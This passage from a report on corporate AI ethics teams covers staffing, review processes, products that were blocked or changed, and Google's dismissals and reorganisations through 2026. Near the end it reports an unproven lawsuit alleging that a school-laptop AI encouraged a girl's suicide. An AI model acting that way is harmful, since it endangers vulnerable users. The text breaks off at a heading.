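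Much of the risk therefore falls on individuals. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who had to tell a team to cancel its launch. He had no protection if he did so, and he thought people in his position were often too junior for such decisions. Many interviewees said the pressure was worse for colleagues from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up.

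These accounts show that practitioners feared retaliation for raising concerns, but the study did not count how often it happened. Fear alone can harm the company, because a specialist who expects to be punished for giving a warning may keep quiet, and managers then lose the chance to act.

### Understaffing and burnout

Deng and colleagues found repeated complaints that responsible AI teams were severely understaffed. Researchers have reported more dedicated jobs since 2024, but practitioners still say that far fewer staff are available for ethics work than for building AI. Companies are particularly short of people with a background in design, user research or policy. They assign engineers to core model development first, which leaves few to test for bias or fix the problems they find. The shortage is worse at start-ups, where people may recognise the risks but have to worry about the company's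 survival.

The shortage affects the quality of the work as well as the amount. Ethics staff often have to work to a schedule and budget set by the product team, and some said they had time only for superficial tests. Others feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Staff also take on tasks outside their job descriptions to keep the work going, which many papers identify as a major cause of burnout. Some practitioners reported that colleagues avoided responsible AI altogether in favor of better-resourced work, which helps prolong the shortage.

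Practitioners were already showing signs of strain in 2019. Rakova and colleagues noticed that some interviewees' tone of voice changed when the conversation turned to accountability or ethical tensions, and a few described stress. Some had left their organisations by the time the researchers submitted their paper in October 2020, but the paper does not establish why.

Ethics staff also worry about whether their team will exist next year. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before the study or after their interview. One said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". At one company, a senior full-time ethics employee had been laid off and a volunteer was informally continuing some of the work, an arrangement close to that of 2019.

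Evidence from outside the West is sparse. Only nine of the 161 papers in the review included participants from Asia. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming for generative AI, or worked closely with those who did. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. They found that organisational resistance and inertia weakened the testing, and that subtler risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release. These complaints resemble those from Western practitioners, which suggests that they are not just a product of Silicon Valley's culture.

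These studies do not show how many people a company should hire, because none compares a small team with a larger one doing the same job. They are more informative about whom to hire. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that ethics teams have their own engineers, because product teams are more willing to work with people who can build part of the solution. Engineers can offer to do some of the work that the team's advice creates for others.

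### Central teams and embedded staff

Practitioners describe advantages in both arrangements, though none of the main studies compares them directly. One interviewee's account to Ahlawat and colleagues shows the weakness of a central team. The team had product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to search the company for products to work on. They often ended up working with colleagues who already cared about ethics, and those colleagues may not have been building the riskiest systems.

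Teams placed within product or engineering divisions learned more about upcoming work and could plan for it. But being close to a product did not determine how much influence they had. The applied scientist with the three-month deadline belonged to a team that had been testing temporary placements with product groups. These placements started at different stages of development and varied in their resources and access to information.

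Embedded specialists may also have to object to their own manager if that manager is responsible for the launch date, a problem the interviews do not explore. The interviews therefore support Microsoft's and Meta's defence of their cuts as far as access goes, but give no reason to think that moving specialists closer to a product gives them more authority.

Central teams are better at building shared tools. One team provided a measurement service to product groups across its company, so that each group did not have to invent its own tests. Others built filters for harmful content that any product could use, which also meant their companies treated it the same way everywhere. Shared tools let a few specialists reach many products. One manager planned to work closely with about 20 high-priority products while building tools for the rest.

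A sensible company would probably want both specialists close to its riskiest products and a central group that maintains the tools and rules. Standard tools still miss problems, though, because a new kind of product may fail in ways nobody has thought to measure.

### Voluntary and required review

In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for voluntary participation. Between 2019 and 2025, they and other colleagues ran more than 70 ethics workshops at Google for about 1,000 people, usually over one or two days each. The facilitators wrote a story about the future effects of the participants' own technology, and the participants played users, regulators and other people it might affect. They then discussed which values were at stake and wrote down commitments for their project. The workshops were not launch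 reviews, and the facilitators could not stop anything.

Lange and colleagues argue that engineers will take part seriously only if they find the exercise and the people running it credible, which they call epistemic trust. They identify 24 ways in which workshops fail. Twenty fall under five headings:

- Relevance: the discussion of fairness never reaches an actual design decision, or the story does not resemble the team's product.
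- Inclusivity: senior staff dominate, or everyone agrees too quickly. In one workshop, a manager used the discussion to justify decisions he had already made. Junior engineers began to challenge him after the facilitators collected written answers before anyone spoke.
- Agency: participants sit and listen, or say that the problem belongs to the legal department.
- Authority: the facilitators get the technology wrong, or seem naive about commercial pressure.
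- Alignment: the team regards ethics as an obstacle, or has no time for it with a deadline approaching.

The other four failures arise when fixing one problem creates another. For example, facilitators can win over a team by showing that ethics is good for the product, but may then find it harder to suggest that the product is a bad idea.

Lange and colleagues offer nine principles in response. Facilitators should tailor the scenario to the project, present the session as collaboration, and know both ethics and the technology. They should make sure junior staff are heard, leave responsibility with the team, and challenge people without attacking them. They should also agree on the goals openly, write the results into existing project documents, and explain the role-play before asking engineers to do it. Much of this advice would improve any workshop, but writing the results into project documents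 is probably the most useful for reducing risk. Teams that put their commitments into their normal planning documents kept returning to them in later discussions, whereas workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little lasting effect.

All this comes from notes, observations and interviews by people assessing their own programme. Every author works or has worked at Google, and several own shares in its parent company. They acknowledge that their judgement may be biased and that they did not formally evaluate the outcomes, so they present their principles as hypotheses.

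Lange and colleagues kept participation voluntary because they expected engineers to resent compulsory ethics. Some participants did arrive hostile after a mandatory training course or ethics review, often because the earlier advice had been impossible to apply. But every team in the programme had volunteered, so Lange and colleagues couldn't compare voluntary participation with compulsory participation. Their experience also shows why a company can't rely on volunteers to prevent incidents. Teams tended to postpone the sessions when a major launch was close, and the teams least interested in ethics may never have signed up.

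The evidence for required review is thinner but favourable. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to approve it. Most of these interviewees liked the system, and one said it caught things that would otherwise have been missed. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams that expected a review had to think about possible harms in advance, so a company gets some of the benefit before the review begins.

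Optional and compulsory review also work in sequence. Where a review started as optional, ethics staff had time to learn how to run it, and product teams to get used to it, before it became compulsory. The hostility that Lange and colleagues met is a good reason to make the change slowly, since a compulsory review that produces useless advice could put engineers off AI ethics for years.

Reviewers may lack the power to refuse a product even when review is compulsory. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed what an imaginary AI company should do. Several groups wanted a veto that nobody could override, held by employees (through whistleblower protections), internal committees, investors and board members. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they were designing an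 ideal company rather than describing a real one. A veto held by so many people would stop some harmful products, but it would also let one mistaken person stop a useful one. Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards are still fairly rare in practice, and that those that exist often lack clear authority.

### Arguments that win support

Ethics staff who cannot stop a product have to persuade the people who can, and their best argument is the law. Ahlawat and colleagues found that preparing for regulation did more than any other tactic to change what product teams did, and Deng and colleagues report that companies start spending money on responsible AI even when they only expect a law. The legal argument works best at companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments.

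Without a legal threat, ethics teams can have little power to change a product. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a change had no legal benefit in the near future and clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Relying on the law also changes what a team works on. Some interviewees saw their teams drop work on explaining AI decisions to users to concentrate on compliance. One complained that the team was now doing right by the business and not by the people who used its products. This may still suit the company, because the team then works on the harms most likely to end in a fine.

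In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Immediate demand from customers may persuade a manager who doubts promises of lasting trust. Other ethics staff present their advice as a way to improve the product. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make something better. This approach is less useful when a problem affects few people. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because it was too small a part of the platform to change the product team's main metrics.

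Reputation is a more awkward argument. In 2019, some practitioners raised it by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. But managers can easily dismiss a scandal that has not happened. Deng and colleagues also found researchers and practitioners who warned that arguments about profit and image encourage companies to do whatever looks good without addressing the underlying harm.

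The argument becomes much stronger after a public failure, and a good team can use that opportunity to prevent the next one. One engineer built a tool to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during periods such as elections and public unrest, and this emergency work led to a broader project on sensitive content.

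## Products that were changed or stopped after an ethics review

Some companies have let panels of senior staff refuse contracts or hold back products. Several of the best-documented cases come from *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews and based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. The three companies set up ethics committees in 2017 and 2018. Before that, technology companies had launched chatbots and photo-tagging tools with few safeguards and dealt with the problems in later updates.

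### Refused contracts and restricted voices

In September 2020, Google's cloud division considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside the company as Lemonaid, reviewed the deal. They concluded that a system trained on past data might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other groups. In October they voted unanimously against the project, and Google turned the client down. The committee also ruled out all other deals on creditworthiness until researchers had made more progress against bias.

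Google gave up the contract and possibly an early lead in the market. But it was only postponing such work, since the committee told the sales team that the division still hoped to build credit products someday. The client could also hire another supplier. The refusal therefore protected Google from a discrimination scandal more reliably than it protected borrowers. US congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that companies asked to sacrifice profits will worry about their shareholders and competitors, which he saw as a reason for regulation.

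Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined because it decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, since nobody would keep the photos for an AI database. IBM lost a custom order, but the refusal probably cost it less than it otherwise would have, because a few months later the company announced that it was giving up its face-recognition service anyway.

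Microsoft's reviewers allowed software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample, but limited who could use it. The software, later sold as Custom Neural Voice, could help people with impaired speech, but it could also fake statements by politicians. The Sensitive Uses panel, which included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft released it fully in February 2021, on condition that the person whose voice it copied had consented and that trained staff approved each purchase. According to Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, the company checks consent by comparing a file supplied by the speaker with the audio used to train the voice. These safeguards caused a long delay and reduced the number of potential buyers.

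These panels had far more power than most of the ethics staff in the interview studies. Many of their members were executives or department heads with other jobs, so a sales manager could not easily appeal to someone more senior. Full-time ethics staff also took part in the decisions. Google Cloud's managing director for responsible AI, for example, sat on two of its committees. But Reuters heard about the decisions from the people who ran the process, and the clients and sales staff who lost out might have described them differently.

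### Reading emotions from faces

Google and Microsoft both restricted software that claims to recognise emotions. In 2020, a Google council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers held back new services of this kind, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. In 2021, a cloud committee began reviewing a service Google had sold since 2015, which labelled photos of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

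In June 2022, Microsoft withdrew a product that customers were already using. Its Face service let other companies' software estimate a person's emotional state, age and gender from a photo. Activists and academics had objected to such tools for years, as Hill (2022) noted in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* Fortune (2022) reported that a two-year review at Microsoft had produced a 27-page Responsible AI Standard, and that the company was changing its existing products to comply with it.

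Microsoft said it withdrew features that inferred emotions from faces after researchers inside and outside the company raised concerns about privacy. The researchers also found no agreed definition of "emotions" and no link between expression and feeling that held across regions and groups of people. New customers lost access to the features immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Customers also had to apply for permission to identify people by their faces. Microsoft lost any revenue from the withdrawn features, and its customers had to rebuild any software that relied on them.

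The withdrawal was only partial, because Microsoft kept the technology for its own accessibility software, such as the Seeing AI app for people with disabilities. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the announcement concerned open-ended access for customers, and called it "not a slam-dunk". Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at Gartner, told VentureBeat that Microsoft was probably acting because it could not control what customers did with the features. Even if that was the reason, limiting access would be a sensible way to reduce risk. It is impossible to say how much credit belongs to Microsoft's reviewers and how much to the outside critics who had made the same points earlier.

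### Twitter's image-cropping algorithm

Twitter started cropping photos automatically in 2018 to keep them a consistent size and let users see more tweets at a glance. It used a model trained on records of where people look in a picture. The model scored each part of a photo for saliency, meaning how likely it was to draw the eye, and Twitter centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

In September 2020, users posted examples in which Twitter's automatic image crop kept a white face and cut out a Black one. Others complained that it focused on women's bodies. Twitter had tested the system for bias before launch and found none, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, each time combining a face from each group in one image and recording which one the model selected. The company admitted it should have published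 this test at the time, and promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

Two members of Twitter's ethics team and a colleague from another research group then ran a larger version, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They used celebrity photos in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairs of groups, they picked one photo at random from each group, placed the two side by side and recorded which contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair. If the model favoured neither group, that point would have fallen in each group's photo about half the time. The table shows the main gaps summarised in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), plus one from the paper.

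| Groups compared | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

Twitter's bias test before launch was reasonably designed but had too few trials to detect gaps like these reliably. With 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by up to seven percentage points. If the model really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would miss the preference about four times in five.

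Yee and colleagues found no evidence for the complaint that crops focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of each sex, at most three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports shirt. They did find a racial gap, but it was hard to explain. When they scored the photos separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Contrast may have been the cause, since lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds that most of the photos had. One user's experiment with 92 trials on plain white backgrounds had found a preference for Black faces.

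Twitter's cropping method made small differences in score matter more. Because it always used the single highest score, a person who scored slightly lower could be cut from the preview every time anyone posted the photo.

Yee and colleagues recommended removing the model instead of correcting its percentages, because even a model that treated every group equally would decide for users how they appeared. In March 2021, Twitter began testing a display that showed standard-sized photos in full, and by May it had extended this to everyone using its iPhone and Android apps. The change made the layout somewhat less consistent, but users in the test liked it.

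The ethics team's influence on Twitter's decision on automatic cropping is uncertain. Twitter had promised to cut back on the feature more than seven months before it published the team's study, so public complaints may already have led to the decision. The team did establish which complaints were justified, and it gave the company a reason not to replace one flawed model with another.

### Whether publishing the flaw helped Twitter

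Twitter released the code for its study and then held a week-long contest in the summer of 2021 that paid outsiders for finding further faults. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, borrowed the idea from computer security, where companies reward people who report weaknesses. The Next Web (2021) reported that Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize for showing that the model favoured conventionally attractive faces: slim, young and feminine, with smooth skin in a light or warm tone. The second and third entries found a bias against people with white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script. The winning result had weaknesses, according to TechSpot's *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*: the pictures had different backgrounds, and one person's ideas about age and femininity shaped the analysis.

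All this gave journalists a second round of stories about a biased algorithm and let outsiders check what Twitter had said. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent study, noted that Twitter's paper and an earlier company blog post described the model's training data differently. But the new findings did limited damage because the original complaint was already public and Twitter had moved away from the algorithm before the contest began.

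Platformer's late-2021 article *How Twitter got research right* contrasted Twitter with Google and Facebook, where unwelcome research had come out through a dismissal and a leak. The writer predicted that openness would make Twitter stronger and more valuable in the long run, but conceded that Twitter was risking less than its larger rivals would have, because its findings were milder.

Twitter had more trouble with another publication that autumn. Its researchers found that the company's ranking algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied. They could not explain why, and Twitter had no fix to announce. The Guardian reported the finding as an admission. Publishing a fault probably harms a company's reputation much less when the company can also say it has fixed it.

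On balance, publishing the cropping study seems to have helped Twitter a little, though nobody measured its effect on users or advertisers. Despite the good press, Twitter closed the ethics team about a year later.

### Companies' own figures on reviews

Google and Microsoft now publish regular reports on their AI reviews. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of all submissions since 2019. A product needs this review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of the cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence.

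Microsoft also counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then assigns requirements to the product, so some of these reviews may have been brief. Neither total shows how many launches the reviewers changed, delayed or refused.

Before Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, its product team and Office of Responsible AI identified unreliable sources and missing information as the two main risks. A user who asks about calf pain, for instance, may not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions and favour credible medical sources, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it. In May 2026, Microsoft released it to a limited group of American adults.

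Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, also went through a Sensitive Uses review. It has to get the user's permission before sending or changing anything, and it refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft gave it to early users in March 2026 and to everyone else in June.

Testers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, found that it might depict children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

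These are real changes, but the product teams might have made many of them without a formal review. For example, a company that offers health advice already has good commercial reasons to use reliable sources. Microsoft went on to release all three products. It also claims it has declined to build certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

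Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that a launch review forum at DeepMind approves model releases, while expert reviewers check the many applications built on those models. One of Google's red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google does not disclose the number of launch reviews or how many releases the forum has refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has refused any.

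Companies also choose which successes to publicise, and nobody can observe the harm that would have followed without a review. If reviewers objected to 100 launches in a year and managers overruled them 95 times, the company could still publish five true success stories. The cases from Google, IBM and Microsoft therefore show that an in-house review can stop or change a product, but not that it usually does.

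## Google: dismissals, reorganisations and changing reporting lines

Google's cloud committee turned down the credit-scoring contract in October 2020. A few weeks later, the best-known dispute in corporate AI ethics began in another part of the company. Google has tried an outside council, a research group, a review team and several committees of senior managers, and it has moved ethics staff to a new manager or division at least five times. Few companies have such a long public record of what happens when the structure of ethics work changes.

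### The council that never met

Google announced its outside advisory council on 26 March 2019. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Another was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank whose positions on transgender rights and immigration angered many employees. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition to remove her. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy, gave up his seat within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

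Google had suffered a public row over a body that had never looked at a product and had no power over its developers. Employees objected to whom Google had honoured as an ethics adviser, an objection that doesn't depend on how much power the adviser has. Google might have avoided the row by asking staff about the names first. It has since relied mainly on its own employees.

### The paper on language models

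Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru jointly led the Ethical AI group in Google's research division. Gebru had co-written a 2018 study which found that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Mitchell had led the work on model cards, short documents that state how well a model performs for different groups of people. The group could not stop a launch. It was valuable to Google partly because outside academics respected its members.

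In the autumn of 2020 the two women and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The paper discussed the risks of ever larger language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the people who suffer the environmental damage are often not the ones who benefit. Nobody can properly check training data on that scale, so the models learn whatever prejudice it contains. Their text is also so fluent that readers may credit them with an understanding they lack. Google had used a language model in its search engine since 2019, so the paper criticised a technology the company depended on. But it was mostly a survey of published research and revealed no company secrets.

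Google's researchers needed internal approval to submit a paper to a conference, and this paper received it in October. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in the research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru said that managers would not tell her who had objected, and that she first learned what the criticisms were when a manager read them to her from a confidential document.

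Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it was sent to the conference before the full review was finished. He said the reviewers then decided that it ignored relevant work on more efficient models and on reducing bias.

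Other researchers disputed that Google normally reviewed papers this way. Nicolas Le Roux, who had worked there, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information and never for their coverage of earlier research. Employees who supported Gebru published internal figures suggesting that authors often gave reviewers a day's notice or less. The draft cited 128 works, and the conference's referees accepted it.

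Dean may still have been right that the paper should have covered newer and more efficient methods, but that would normally be a reason to ask for changes. A company that enforces a rule against one critical paper after ignoring it for others will appear to be suppressing criticism, whatever its motives.

Gebru replied with a list of conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. If Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in the research group and their allies, complaining about her treatment and urging colleagues to stop spending time on diversity paperwork that changed nothing. On 2 December Kacholia answered that Google would not meet the conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately, because her message to the list was not how a manager should behave.

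Google has maintained that Gebru resigned. She says she had offered to discuss a leaving date but had not yet resigned when the company fired her. The two sides agree on most of the events, and her description seems to fit them better, because Google chose the date and gave her conduct as the reason for not waiting.

### The protest and the second dismissal

About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outsiders signed a protest letter. Gebru's team sent management a list of demands, including a new position for her and Kacholia's removal from the team's reporting line. Nine members of Congress wrote to Google with questions. Sundar Pichai apologised to staff for the doubts the episode had raised about whether people like Gebru had a place at the company, and promised an inquiry.

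Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021. According to press reports, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how managers had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Both accounts can be true, because an employee can break a security rule while looking for evidence of discrimination.

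Google ended its inquiry into Gebru's departure on the day it fired the team's other head, and this timing kept the first dispute in the news. It told staff that the inquiry was over but did not publish the findings. It promised new procedures for sensitive departures and said that it would consider progress on diversity when assessing senior executives.

### What the dispute cost

Staff departures were the first consequence for Google. David Baker, an engineering director, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Samy Bengio left on 6 April. He had managed hundreds of researchers, and the Ethical AI group had come to see him as an important ally, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Others were interviewing for jobs elsewhere. Two more members of the group joined Gebru's new research institute in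 2022.

Google also lost some of its standing with outside researchers. The conference that had accepted the paper suspended Google's sponsorship for that year. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, which support under-represented researchers, announced that they would no longer take Google's money, although Black in AI was not a neutral party because Gebru had helped found it.

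Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked researchers to take care to be positive in at least one paper. This made Google's ethics research less credible, because readers had a reason to doubt any favourable finding, even an honest one.

When BloombergQuint asked about the fallout, a Google spokesperson said the company had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in the previous year. The spokesperson described the amount of activity but not whether anyone at the company had acted on the work, which fits the pattern Meyer and Rowan described.

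None of this is visible in Google's accounts. Revenue at its parent company, Alphabet, rose 41% in 2021 to about $258 billion. A loss of 0.01% of that, about $26 million, would exceed the $20 million dispute assumed for the imaginary company earlier, but outsiders could not have noticed it. The damage among researchers, employees and journalists was well documented, but there is no sign that it reached users or advertisers. It probably harmed recruitment most, in a field where a few hundred specialists know one another.

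A later dismissal suggests that ethics staff can embarrass a company with a false alarm as well as with a warning it should have heeded. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI organisation, was testing a chatbot called LaMDA for discriminatory language when he became convinced that it was sentient. Managers examined his evidence and rejected it, and in June 2022 he took the story to the Washington Post. Google fired him in July for breaking confidentiality rules. Most AI researchers thought he was mistaken. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper Google had tried to withdraw, had warned that fluent text could mislead people about what lay behind it.

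### From one manager to another

Google had two main groups of ethics staff, which it reorganised separately. One group studied AI models and published papers, while the other, the Responsible Innovation team, checked projects against the company's AI principles.

| Date | Staff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible AI researchers | Put under one executive, Marian Croak, within the research division |
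| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Moved into the compliance office, part of global affairs |
| April 2023 | Responsible AI researchers | Stayed in the research division when Google's main AI group left it for DeepMind |
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation | Lost its leader; 90% of staff moved to trust and safety, also part of global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Moved to DeepMind |
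| September 2026 | About 90 responsibility staff at DeepMind | Moved to global affairs |

Google appointed Croak the day before it dismissed Mitchell. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described the appointment as an attempt to stabilise the groups working on ethics. Croak, an experienced engineer and vice-president, took charge of what Google called a new centre of expertise in responsible AI, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. She still reported to Dean. The change removed the Ethical AI group from Kacholia's management, as its members had asked, but some of them complained that they had learned about it from the press. A new manager could do little about the original grievance, because Google had assigned nobody to settle disputes between researchers and the executives who approved their papers.

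Responsible Innovation was more directly connected to products. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 and staffed it with specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In January 2024 it had about 30 people, while Alphabet had about 182,000 employees, a ratio of about one to 6,000. Google's other reviewers and committees shared the work, but a team that small could have examined only a fraction of the company's projects in any depth.

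The clearest account of the team's influence concerns Bard, the chatbot Google released in March 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. In April, The New York Times reported that two of the team's reviewers had recommended against the launch because Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Gennai then edited their report, removing the recommendation and, according to the newspaper's sources, playing down the risks. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed, and that it was not their job to decide whether a product should go ahead. Google said the discussions had led it to release Bard as a limited experiment.

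If Gennai's description is right, the team's job was to describe risks, not to recommend against a launch. Its advice may well have made the launch more cautious. But executives who read the final report could not have known that two of the reviewers would have blocked the product.

Gennai left her post in January 2024, and Google divided the team. About three people stayed in the compliance office and the rest moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody seems to have lost their job, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that employees doubted whether the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

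A few weeks later Google had to stop its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, because it had depicted German soldiers of the Nazi era as people of colour. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Engineers had built most of the product before the split. There is no public record of who reviewed the feature or what they advised, so the incident does not support blaming the split, or blaming too much concern about diversity, as a critic of ethics teams might.

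When Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023, it left its responsible AI researchers in the research division under James Manyika, a senior vice-president, at some distance from the people who built the models. A year later it moved them to DeepMind, saying this would bring them closer to the models and make responsibility and accountability clearer. The move was a sensible correction of a separation Google had created, but the researchers had to adjust to two new arrangements in a year. Interviewees at other companies said that ethics staff lose the contacts they rely on with each such change.

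Google also changed the standard that its reviewers apply. In February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI principles. A team that checks projects against published principles can only be as strict as those principles, regardless of who manages it.

### The move to global affairs

In February 2026, Laurie Richardson and Helen King wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that Google's approach was now "fully embedded within our product development and research lifecycles". Richardson ran trust and safety, and King was in charge of responsibility at DeepMind.

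On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a new leadership structure for DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped being its chief executive, and Google did not appoint a successor. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. One called the change a small step in a gradual trend.

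Three weeks later, staff learned that the responsibility unit would leave DeepMind. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal had read the internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some employees asked to transfer to research groups that were staying at DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES dated the change to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. It also reported another concern inside the company, that the unit would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

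Google said it made the move because its responsibility teams could do more to shape safety across its models and products if they were closer together. That is plausible. Trust and safety and the compliance office were both already in global affairs in 2024, so the move probably puts the people who test models in the same division as the people who check products. A policy division also has to answer to regulators when something goes wrong, so its executives may take a warning more seriously than a research manager trying to finish a model.

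The staff's objections are at least as strong. Global affairs lobbies governments, and its lobbyists would rather tell a minister that Google's models are safe than explain a test in which one gave useful help with a biological weapon. An executive in charge of both lobbying and testing is under some pressure to test less or to describe the results gently. Access is perhaps the more immediate problem, because staff in another division tend to hear about a model's new abilities later. Google itself emphasised closeness in 2024 and hasn't explained why it matters less now, when its models can do far more.

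The refused transfers weaken Google's case. Letting a few specialists stay in DeepMind would have kept some of the contact that staff feared losing, without much disruption to the new arrangement. The transfers may have been refused because Google wanted to keep the unit whole or because the research groups had no vacancies.

The transferred staff's formal powers may matter more than which department they belong to. They could be as influential as before if they still sit on the DeepMind forum that approves model releases, or if the forum can't approve a model without their test results. If they now only give advice, they have lost much of their influence. It is not publicly known which is true.

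### Since September 2026

Little has emerged about how the transfer has gone, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the unit's access to models got worse. The next public dispute was about what DeepMind's employees may say. Many of them had signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave. In early November the Washington Post reported that staff were petitioning managers to remove this clause, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

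Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the agreement against people who had left. It had begun dropping the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee argued that a clause nobody can enforce exists to intimidate people. The employee has a point, because a researcher deciding whether to speak publicly can't be sure that Google won't try to enforce it later.

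Such a clause makes public criticism less likely, at least for a time, so a finance director might see it as a cheap way to avoid another dispute like Gebru's. In this case it also gave journalists a story about a company silencing its own experts. Biddle and colleagues suggested asking whether former employees may speak freely as one way to identify a symbolic ethics office. At Google, the answer currently depends on when a person was hired.

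The unit that moved also studies how chatbots affect users' mental health. The A.V. Club reports that parents in North Carolina have sued Google, alleging that the AI on a school laptop encouraged a seventh-grade girl to kill herself and helped her plan it. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. If the case goes ahead, the parents' lawyers may ask what Google's specialists knew about such risks and whom they told. The answers could provide evidence of the unit's influence that Google does not publish.

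### Whether the team or the handling caused the damage

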